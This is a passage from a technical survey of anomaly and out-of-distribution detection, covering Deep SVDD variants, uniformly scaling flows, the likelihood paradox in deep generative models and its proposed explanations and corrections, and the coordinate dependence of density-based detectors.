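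Another remedy, *DASVDD* (2021) by Hojjati and Armanfard, keeps the decoder and adds the autoencoder's copying error to the distance from the centre. A network that sends every image to one point can produce only one output, so collapse now raises the loss, and training can safely move the centre as well. The two terms need careful weighting, because either can dominate. The network can also lower the distance term without improving the detector. If the encoder shrinks all its outputs towards the centre by a factor of 1,000 and the decoder magnifies them again, the squared distances fall by a factor of a million, but the copies and the ranking of the inputs stay the same.

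### Uniformly scaling flows

A loss that charges for shrinking would remove this escape. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, showed that density estimation supplies one. A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network φ that turns the data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It gives an exact density for each input:

p(x) = p_base(φ(x)) × |det J(x)|

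Here p_base is the density of the simple distribution. The determinant of J(x), the matrix of derivatives of φ, measures how much the network stretches volume around x. If φ(x) = 3x on a line, the outputs are three times as spread out as the inputs, so the density at x is three times the density at φ(x).

In a *uniformly scaling flow*, the determinant has the same value κ everywhere. Take a Gaussian base centred at c with a variance of ½ in each direction, so that p_base(z) is proportional to exp(−‖z − c‖²). Then

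−log p(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − log |κ| + constant

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a flow, minimises the average of this over the training data:

(1/n) × Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − log |κ|

The first part is the Deep SVDD distance term. The second replaces weight decay and prevents collapse, because mapping all the data to one point would require κ to approach 0, which sends −log |κ| to infinity.

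One dimension is enough to see the balance. Let the data be a standard Gaussian, c = 0 and φ(x) = wx. The average loss is w² − log w:

| w | Deep SVDD term | −log w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Deep SVDD's term improves as w shrinks, but the total is lowest at w = 0.707, where the outputs have the same variance as the base.

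A flow has the opposite weakness. If a pixel is black in every training image, the flow can stretch that coordinate without penalty, raising κ without limit. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps |κ| near 1.

To keep the determinant constant, they build the flow from *additive coupling* layers. Each layer splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + h(a), where h can be any neural network. Subtracting h(a) reverses the step, and the determinant is always 1. A linear layer at the end sets the overall scale. The more common *affine coupling* also multiplies b by a factor that depends on a, so the determinant varies with the input.

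A constant determinant means that the distance from c ranks inputs in the order of the flow's density, which Deep SVDD does not guarantee. Abu Zaid and colleagues give an example with Gaussian data in d dimensions, where φ maps each x to a point at a distance of 1/(α‖x‖) from the centre. The average loss is 1/(α²(d − 2)), which approaches zero as α grows. With d = 10 and α = 10, it is 0.00125. But an input at a distance of 1 from the middle of the data scores 0.01 and one at a distance of 10 scores 0.0001, so the far more unusual input looks more normal.

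A plain ReLU network without biases can't compute that map, because doubling its input must double its output. But it maps x = 0, the densest point of this Gaussian, to 0, which scores ‖c‖². Once training brings the average loss below ‖c‖², some less likely inputs must score lower than the most likely one.

The agreement with density has two drawbacks. A flow's output needs as many dimensions as its input, so the network can't discard irrelevant detail as Deep SVDD does. Like other density models of raw images, it also sometimes assigns higher density to images from outside the class than to images in it.

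Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore tested the idea on features from pretrained networks. They took three existing detectors that apply affine flows to such features and swapped in uniformly scaling ones. The datasets, MVTec AD and VisA, contain photographs of manufactured goods, and the task is to pick out the defective items. The AUROC averages over three runs were:

| Detector | MVTec AD: affine | MVTec AD: uniform | VisA: affine | VisA: uniform |
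|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
| U-Flow | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| CFlow | 0.725 | 0.908 | 0.825 | 0.884 |

The largest gain, CFlow's, was mostly in reliability. On metal nuts, the affine CFlow averaged 0.326 with a standard deviation of 0.426, so at least one of its runs did far worse than chance, while the uniform version averaged 0.993. Abu Zaid and colleagues used the detectors' original settings without tuning them for each product, and they note that their figures are lower than published ones. Careful tuning might have improved the affine CFlow's results. FastFlow was already stable, and switching to the uniform version made practically no difference to its average. Additive coupling alone lowered FastFlow's MVTec AD result by 0.07, and the extra linear layers made up the loss.

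### Variants that use labelled anomalies

A few labelled anomalies also discourage collapse. Deep SAD, a 2019 extension of Deep SVDD, adds 1/‖φ(x) − c‖² to the loss for each labelled anomaly x, which becomes infinite if the anomaly reaches the centre. One anomaly isn't enough, because the network could move that image away and send everything else to c. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* notes that no result establishes how many are needed. Labelled anomalies still improved detection when Chong and colleagues added a tenth of the images from one other class, raising Deep SVDD's average score on CIFAR-10 from 0.679 to 0.809.

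Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, use two balls with the same centre. In-class points should lie inside the smaller ball, of squared radius R², and labelled anomalies outside the larger one, of squared radius R² + ρ². Their method, IMD-AD, makes R small and the margin ρ large:

minimise R² − νρ² + penalties for points on the wrong side + weight decay

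The first three terms can fall no lower than 0 if the network collapses, but they go below 0 if it separates the two groups, so collapse is no longer the best solution. IMD-AD also learns the centre c and radius R through the weights and bias of a final layer. In the expansion of ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², the weights are −2c, which multiplies φ(x), and the bias is the constant ‖c‖² − R². Fixing the length of c at 1 keeps c away from zero.

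IMD-AD averaged 0.965 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.834 on CIFAR-10, compared with Deep SVDD's published 0.648 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is very uneven because Yang and colleagues also trained on 10% of the images from the other classes. For CIFAR-10, this means about 4,500 labelled anomalies beside 5,000 in-class images, and the anomalies came from the same nine classes as those in the test. This makes the task close to ordinary two-class classification.

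*Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo, 2026) also uses a margin but keeps the kernel. Its method, DLM-SVDD, alternates between fitting a kernel SVDD boundary to the network's current features and training the network, with that boundary fixed, to move points to their proper sides. When fitting the boundary, it raises each violation to a power p. With p = 2, the paper's usual choice, a violation twice as large is penalised four times as much, so a few bad errors matter more than many slight ones.

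| Labelled anomalies per 100 in-class images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.962 |
| 50 | 0.982 | 0.971 |
| 75 | 0.984 | 0.972 |

DLM-SVDD did much better than IMD-AD with far fewer anomalies, but it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hu and colleagues had already raised HRN's CIFAR-10 average from 0.713 to 0.966 by giving it ImageNet features. They used no labelled anomalies and first removed 229 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10. DLM-SVDD's advantage over IMD-AD therefore probably comes mostly from pretraining, and little from the kernel or the power p.

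## Image densities that rank the wrong inputs higher, since 2018

The idea of protecting a neural network with a density estimate is much older than Deep SVDD. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop identified inputs unlike the training data as an important source of errors once a network is in routine use. He measured how novel an input is by estimating the density of the training inputs, with the network to be distrusted wherever that density falls below a threshold. He demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

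The density estimators of the time needed far too many examples to handle images. Deep generative models, networks that learn to produce new images, seemed to solve this problem because several kinds also give a density for any image. Speakers on a workshop panel in 2017 still proposed Bishop's safeguard. A year later, researchers found that these models often gave higher densities to images from outside the class than to images from within it.

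### How a flow computes a density

On a log scale, a normalizing flow's density for an image x is the sum of two parts:

log p(x) = log p_base(φ(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The first part is high when the flow maps x close to the centre of the base distribution. The second, the *volume term*, is high when the flow stretches the space around x.

An affine coupling layer rescales half of the coordinates, which is 1,536 of them for a CIFAR-10 image, so even factors close to 1 can together change the density greatly. If every factor is 1.1, the layer multiplies the density by 1.1^1536, or about 4 × 10^63.

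Researchers usually call the density that a trained model gives to an input its *likelihood*, and for images they often report it in *bits per dimension*:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

Fewer bits mean a higher density. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a density spread evenly over all possible images gives exactly 8 bits per dimension.

### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained two copies of a flow called Glow, one on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They then gave each flow images from a dataset it had not been trained on, which for the CIFAR-10 flow was SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

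| Training data | Bits per dimension, in-class test images | Bits per dimension, OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 dimensions. A typical house number therefore had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, although the flow had trained only on the photographs. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher densities, so a few extreme images can't explain the difference.

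This reversal is known as the *likelihood paradox*. It is puzzling because a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers. The flow does give some unfamiliar images a low density, however. Images of random pixels averaged 15.8 bits per dimension, where more bits mean a lower density, while a plain grey image took only 0.589.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal elsewhere. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave higher densities to SVHN, and Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher densities to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and the variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short random code, also ranked MNIST above FashionMNIST and SVHN above CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped,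 because SVHN had higher densities throughout training.

The effect does not occur when the training and test datasets are swapped. Flows trained on SVHN correctly gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 images, and flows trained on MNIST correctly gave lower densities to images of clothing.

### Narrow data inside broad data

Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two parts of the likelihood and found that the base density was slightly lower for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope. The volume term more than offset this difference, giving SVHN the higher total likelihood. To test whether the volume term was the cause, they trained a version of Glow with additive coupling, which makes that term the same for every image, but SVHN images still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

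This constant-volume flow is simple enough for an approximate calculation. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so data that spread further from the peak have a lower average log-density. Under a standard Gaussian, for example, the average −log p per dimension is 1.42 for the Gaussian's own draws and 1.04 for draws from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the width. The narrower data therefore have a higher average log-density, even though the model describes the broader data exactly.

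SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean pixel values, but SVHN varies less. Adding up the variances over all pixel positions gives 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three colour channels of SVHN, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the constant-volume flow, Nalisnick and colleagues derive

average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance, σ² is the variance of the base distribution, and each α depends on the flow's weights. Squares can't be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the weights are.

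The formula is a crude approximation because it expands the log-density around a single point and leaves out the derivatives of the coupling networks, the nonlinear part of the flow. Its main prediction still held. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The ranking of the datasets by likelihood under the ImageNet flow also matched the order of their variances.

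### The typical set

In high dimensions, a probability density can be highest where almost no data fall. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet a random draw lies about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre, and 95% of draws lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from it. The density at the centre is about 10^667 times higher than at that distance, but there is so much more space further out that almost no draws fall near the centre. If the centre is a plain grey image, the Gaussian will almost never generate anything like it.

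A level set doesn't exclude this centre. The smallest region with 95% of the probability is a ball of radius 56.6, and it includes the grey image. Information theory offers another region, the *typical set*, which contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the *entropy* H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell around radius 55.4. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed that in-class images lie in the model's typical set, while images of house numbers lie closer to the peak. If so, a detector should flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low.

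Their test works on a batch of images from one source. It averages −log p over the batch, subtracts the average over the training set, and flags the batch if the difference is too large in either direction. To set the limit, it draws many batches from held-out in-class images and measures how far their averages stray. With Glow, the test flagged these shares of OOD batches, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%:

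| Training data | OOD data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation, which makes even a small shift in the mean detectable. A detector that must judge one image at a time can't average, and the low rates for batches of two suggest how hard it is to judge single images.

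Averaging doesn't help when the likelihoods coincide. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size in the table. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new CelebA images. An image can have an ordinary likelihood, and so be in the typical set, without resembling the class.

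Choi and colleagues had tried a more literal version, which flags an image if the flow maps it too far from the Gaussian's shell. When Nalisnick and colleagues compared methods, a version of this test missed every batch of MNIST images under a flow trained on FashionMNIST. A trained flow doesn't necessarily turn its data into a true Gaussian, so the shell may be in the wrong place.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report AUROCs for typicality scores with a different flow, ResFlow. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the entropy-based score raised AUROC from 0.026 to 0.887. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the same score lowered AUROC from 0.635 to 0.363, because the plain likelihood already ranked most of those pairs correctly.

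### Image complexity

Photographs of house numbers are simpler than photographs of frogs and lorries, with larger areas of even colour. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà and colleagues tested whether simplicity alone raises the likelihood. They took random noise and averaged neighbouring pixels over larger and larger blocks. The images differed only in block size, and those with larger blocks, which were smoother, had higher likelihoods.

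Serrà and colleagues measured the complexity of real images by compressing each one with a standard lossless compressor, such as PNG, and recording the file size. Across datasets, file size and likelihood had a correlation below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST, whichever compressor they used. Most of the variation in likelihood therefore reflected how simple an image was, and they concluded that file size alone would detect OOD images about as accurately as the likelihood.

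Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x), in bits, from the number of bits the model needs:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a model encodes a frog image at 3.5 bits per dimension and a house number at 2.4, while PNG, a general-purpose compressor, uses 6 and 4. Subtracting PNG's figures from the model's gives scores of −2.5 and −1.6. The house number now looks more anomalous because the trained model improves on PNG by less for that image.

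*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) interprets this score in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. The compressed size approximates this length. Under this interpretation, an image is suspicious if a short program can produce it but encoding it with the model takes many bits.

### Background statistics and likelihood ratios

Another proposal blames the background. If an image consisted of a background and an independent object, its log-likelihood would be the sum of two parts, and a large, smooth background could outweigh an unfamiliar object. In 2019 Ren and colleagues trained a second model on perturbed copies of the training images, meant to preserve the background statistics while spoiling the object. With p₀ as the density of this background model, the score is

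s(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

If both models give the background the same density, that density cancels in the ratio, leaving only the evidence about the object. The complexity correction has the same form. Salehi and colleagues explain that treating the compressor as a model with p₀(x) = 2^(−L(x)) makes the corrected score a likelihood ratio against a universal reference.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, applied both corrections to the same trained flows. Each column names the training data first and the OOD data second:

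| AUROC | FashionMNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | MNIST / FashionMNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.944 | 0.302 |

Reversing the plain likelihood score would raise the result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.937, but lower the result for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.013. Without OOD examples, nobody can tell whether to reverse the score on a new problem.

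Both corrections improve detection on the first two pairs and worsen it on the last two. When the training images are house numbers, a photograph of a frog stands out partly because it is complex, so subtracting its complexity removes a useful signal. Researchers often leave out easy pairs like the last two, and Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the corrections had in effect overfitted to the hard ones.

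The size of the effect depends heavily on the flow. With ResFlow, Kim and Yoon obtained 0.851 for the likelihood ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.299 for Kamkari and colleagues. But on MNIST against FashionMNIST, the ratio scored 0.087 and the complexity correction 0.341, while the plain likelihood scored 0.979. The paradox also did not appear on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where ResFlow's plain likelihood scored 0.880 after Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images and copied the grey channel three times.

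### Coupling layers and local patterns

The explanations so far concern the data. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson looked at what the flow learns. They found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming an image, neither of which is specific to the training set.

A coupling layer makes this easy. A layer that keeps every second pixel can predict each pixel in between from its neighbours, subtract the prediction and stretch the remainder. The better the prediction, the more the layer can stretch the remainder without pushing it far from the centre of the Gaussian, and stretching raises the density. Neighbouring pixels predict well for frogs and even better for house numbers, which have more areas of even colour. This would also account for the high volume term that Nalisnick and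 colleagues measured for SVHN.

Kirichenko and colleagues changed the model rather than the score. They altered the coupling layers to make it harder for the flow to copy from neighbouring pixels, which forced it to use the larger structure of the image and improved detection. They also note that properties that help a flow generate sharp, faithful images can make it a worse detector.

Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders show the same reversal without them. But PixelCNN also predicts pixels from those around them, so the explanation could extend to any model that gains most of its likelihood from local patterns.

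### Low intrinsic dimension

Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a flow can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate them if the region they occupy is small enough. Kamkari and colleagues attribute the small volume to low intrinsic dimension. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

They illustrate this with a model in three dimensions that has two distant clusters. The in-class cluster is a flat disc, with a width of σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The other cluster is a thin needle, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two, and only a small share δ of the model's draws land in it. Comparing the densities at the two centres gives

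density of needle / density of disc ≈ δ × σ/ε

If δ is 0.001 and σ is 10,000 times ε, the needle is ten times as dense as the disc, although only one draw in a thousand comes from it. Each further dimension that the OOD data lack multiplies this ratio by another σ/ε. If they have ten fewer dimensions and σ/ε is 10, the OOD cluster can be 10,000 times as dense even if only one draw in a million comes from it.

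This also explains why the paradox occurs only when the OOD images are simpler than the training images. If they were more complex, a high density over their larger region would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such images. This doesn't explain why a flow would concentrate density in the particular tiny region where house numbers lie. Kamkari and colleagues rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' account of local patterns to explain that.

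Their detector estimates the intrinsic dimension around each image from the flow itself. The flow generates x from a point z, and its matrix of derivatives describes how far x moves when z moves in each of 3,072 independent directions. The estimate is the number of directions in which x moves by more than a small cutoff. To choose the cutoff without OOD images, Kamkari and colleagues match the counts to a separate estimate based on the nearest neighbours of training images. The decision then has two thresholds:

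- if the likelihood is low, flag x;
- if the likelihood is high but the dimension is low, flag x;
- if both are high, accept x.

With the same flows as before, the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.951 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It matched the plain likelihood on the two easy pairs in the table. CIFAR-10 against CelebA remained difficult, with an AUROC of 0.655.

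These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. With two thresholds, many pairs of settings give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues build the curve from the best pair at each rate. Finding the best pair requires OOD images. A user without any would have to fix both thresholds in advance and could detect far fewer OOD images than the curve indicates. The dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ greatly from those of established methods, although detection only requires them to be in the right order.

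### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Like the denoising autoencoder that Spigler used for one-class recognition, it learns the direction in which the density rises. Following those directions continuously defines a flow, so a diffusion model also gives a likelihood.

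Better image generation did not remove the paradox. Kamkari and colleagues tested several scores on diffusion models and compared them with a *normalized autoencoder*, a density model that its designers built for OOD detection at some cost to image quality:

| AUROC | FashionMNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | MNIST / FashionMNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
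| Likelihood ratio | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.224 | 0.326 |
| Reconstruction | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The diffusion model's likelihood is almost exactly as bad as the flow's at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Goodier and Campbell's ratio method averages the model's denoising loss over several noise levels. It follows the familiar pattern of improving detection on hard pairs of datasets while making it much worse on easy ones.

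The reconstruction method, which Graham and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't use the likelihood. It scores an image by how badly the diffusion model restores it after noise is added. Unlike a plain autoencoder, the model can't just copy the image, because the noise has destroyed part of it. The method did well on all these pairs except CelebA, but it uses a pretrained network to compare the original with the restored image, so some of its success may come from that network. Kamkari and colleagues also changed the setting of both rival methods, so their figures differ from the published ones.

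### Entropy and added noise

An identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem applied to the paradox shows how the data and the model share the blame. For images from a distribution Q, the average number of bits that a model p needs is

average of −log₂ p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q, p)

The entropy H(Q) is the smallest average negative log-likelihood that any model could reach on data from the true distribution Q. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q, p), which is never negative, is the amount by which model p's average exceeds H(Q).

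In results from Nalisnick and colleagues, a flow trained on SVHN encodes SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes SVHN images at 2.389 and CIFAR-10 images at 3.464. If we treat each flow's figure on its own dataset as that dataset's entropy, using the wrong model for SVHN adds only 0.332 bits per dimension, far too little to make up for the difference in entropy of about 1.4.

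Kim and Yoon tested this account by adding Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels, raised the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 from close to 0 to nearly 1. The house numbers remain legible under such faint noise, so the likelihood must depend far more on fine grain than on what a picture shows.

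A working detector can't add noise only to OOD images, because it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to find the highest similarity, λ, between the features of the input and those of any training image. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the input and computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. A similarity of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.04, and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.16. A second version gives the flow only the noise, without the image.

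| AUROC | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | FashionMNIST / MNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| SPEM, noise only | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The flow adds nothing here. It gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so when it receives only noise, its output is a slightly less precise copy of the similarity. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that SPEM doesn't beat similarity alone in this table, but argue that it can when the similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced λ with random numbers that alone gave an AUROC of about 0.76. With a flow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, SPEM then reached 0.816. But that flow's likelihood scores 0.997 on the same pair without added noise, so the combination did much worse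 than the flow alone.

The results are stronger as an explanation than as a detection method. They also rely on classifier features, which Li and colleagues criticise as a basis for OOD detection.

### Why tables are less affected

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for the paradox in the 47 tabular datasets of ADBench. They trained a flow with additive coupling on half of the normal rows of each table and used the plain likelihood as the score. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. The runner-up scored 0.836, Deep SVDD 0.769 and the one-class SVM 0.656. Each method used the same settings on every dataset, chosen for the best average AUROC. This choice requires labelled anomalies, but they made it the same way for all the methods.

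A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard. Kim and colleagues therefore count a result as paradoxical only if most other methods beat the flow and all those that beat it do so by more than a set margin. This definition is lenient, since a single method with a tiny lead over the flow keeps a result from counting as paradoxical, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that leniency. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and 8 of the 13 other methods also did worse than chance. No method beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any tabular dataset.

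One reason they give is that tables have fewer columns than images have pixels. If OOD data have a lower entropy in each dimension, and the penalty for the wrong model doesn't make up for it, the gap in log-likelihood grows with the number of dimensions. To check this, Kim and colleagues reduced images to a smaller number of approximately independent components before training a flow:

| AUROC | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
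|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

With fewer dimensions, both the failures and the successes became less extreme. The first two pairs still stayed below 0.5 even at 30 components, so the number of dimensions affects how severe the reversal is but does not fully explain it.

The other reason is that columns in a table, such as age and income, depend on one another less than neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of coordinates. The ratio is at most 0.02 for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tables they list. Among the 28 tables where the flow didn't finish in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. That figure is hard to interpret without the same percentage for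 the tables where it did.

### Probabilistic circuits

A likelihood reduces everything a model has learned about an input to one number, whereas *probabilistic circuits* make more of that information available. A circuit starts with simple distributions of single variables and combines them in layers. Product nodes multiply the densities of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of several densities over the same group. Every node is therefore a distribution over one pixel, a patch or the whole image, and the final node gives the usual likelihood.

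Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, record the likelihood at many nodes of a probabilistic circuit and average each one over a batch of inputs. They compare these averages with the values expected under the circuit and flag the batch if the overall distance exceeds a threshold. They can calculate the expected values exactly, and the threshold approximately, from the circuit's weights without held-out data. The nodes with the largest differences show which part of the image changed. When a circuit trained on zeros received eights, these nodes clustered around the centre, where an 8 has a stroke that a 0 lacks.

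In the MNIST test, each circuit learned one digit from black-and-white images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and the other digits were OOD. The tests aimed at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and these are their detection rates:

| Score | Single images | Batches of 10 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods at many nodes | 42% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Typicality | 62% | 94% | 98% |
| Final likelihood only | 50% | 91% | 98% |

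The extra nodes help with batches but not with single images, where typicality did better. On five tabular datasets, the new test detected 72% of OOD batches of ten, compared with 28% for the final likelihood. It detected only 4% of single OOD rows. *Membership Circuits*, also from 2026, tests single inputs by combining the results of significance tests at each node.

With large batches, the test detects the circuit's own errors as well as changes in the data. For batches of 1,000 real in-class images, the false-alarm rate was 18% at 7 by 7 pixels and 82% at the full 28 by 28, because the circuit no longer described the digits accurately enough for real images to pass the test.

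## What no detector can learn from one class alone, since 2020

Better training might remove the circuit's errors, but in 2020 Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued that even a perfect density model is not guaranteed to flag every input from outside the class. Other researchers soon proved broader limits on what any detector can learn from one class, and worked out which extra assumptions remove these limits.

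### Densities in different coordinates

The same object can have many numerical descriptions. For example, a camera can record brightness on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, and either version can be converted into the other. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) therefore propose that, with unlimited data and an unlimited model, a detector's decisions should not change when a continuous, invertible function f replaces every input x with f(x). Classifiers meet this standard because, with enough labelled images, they learn the same division into cats and dogs on either scale.

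Densities do not meet this requirement, because the change of variables formula, which normalizing flows also use, divides the density at each point x by |det J(x)|, the factor by which f stretches the space around x.

Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The level set containing 95% of the probability is everything above 0.224, so a density detector flags the point 0.1, where the density is 0.2, and accepts 0.9, where it is 1.8. If we instead describe each point by its square, u = x², we divide the density by the derivative, 2x, and the new density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere. The two points become 0.01 and 0.81, and no threshold on the density can separate them.

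This works because u is the probability of drawing a value below x. The same substitution makes any continuous distribution on a line uniform. In higher dimensions, applying it to the first coordinate, then to the second given the first, and so on, makes the data uniform on a cube. Le Lan and Dinh require only that the density be positive throughout a convex region.

The typicality test, which compares −log p(x) with the entropy, fails in the same way. In the original coordinate the entropy is −0.19, and −log p(x) is much further from it at x = 0.1 than at x = 0.9. In the coordinate u, the entropy is 0 and −log p is 0 at every point, so every point passes.

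Other coordinates reverse the verdict. Take the interval of u that has length 0.05 and is centred on 0.81, and stretch it tenfold. Its density falls to 0.1 while the rest stays at 1:

| Coordinate | Density at 0.1 | Density at 0.9 | Distance from entropy at 0.1 | Distance from entropy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| u = x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u, stretched around 0.81 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.19 |

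Both tests now flag 0.9 as the anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching a single coordinate can turn the density into almost any continuous positive function of the input, so the inputs can be ranked in any order.

### Representation as prior knowledge

People don't normally measure handwriting in such contrived coordinates. They choose pixels or learned features because they believe that distances there reflect differences that matter, which is a form of prior knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh accept that such knowledge is necessary, but they object that users of density methods rarely state or justify it, and that familiar coordinates can mislead too. To show this, they made a picture from mostly near-black pixels and a few white ones. The near-black shades filled a thousand times the volume of the white ones in colour space, so the rare white pixels had the same density as the common black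 ones. A density threshold picked out a particular dark grey instead of the white pixels.

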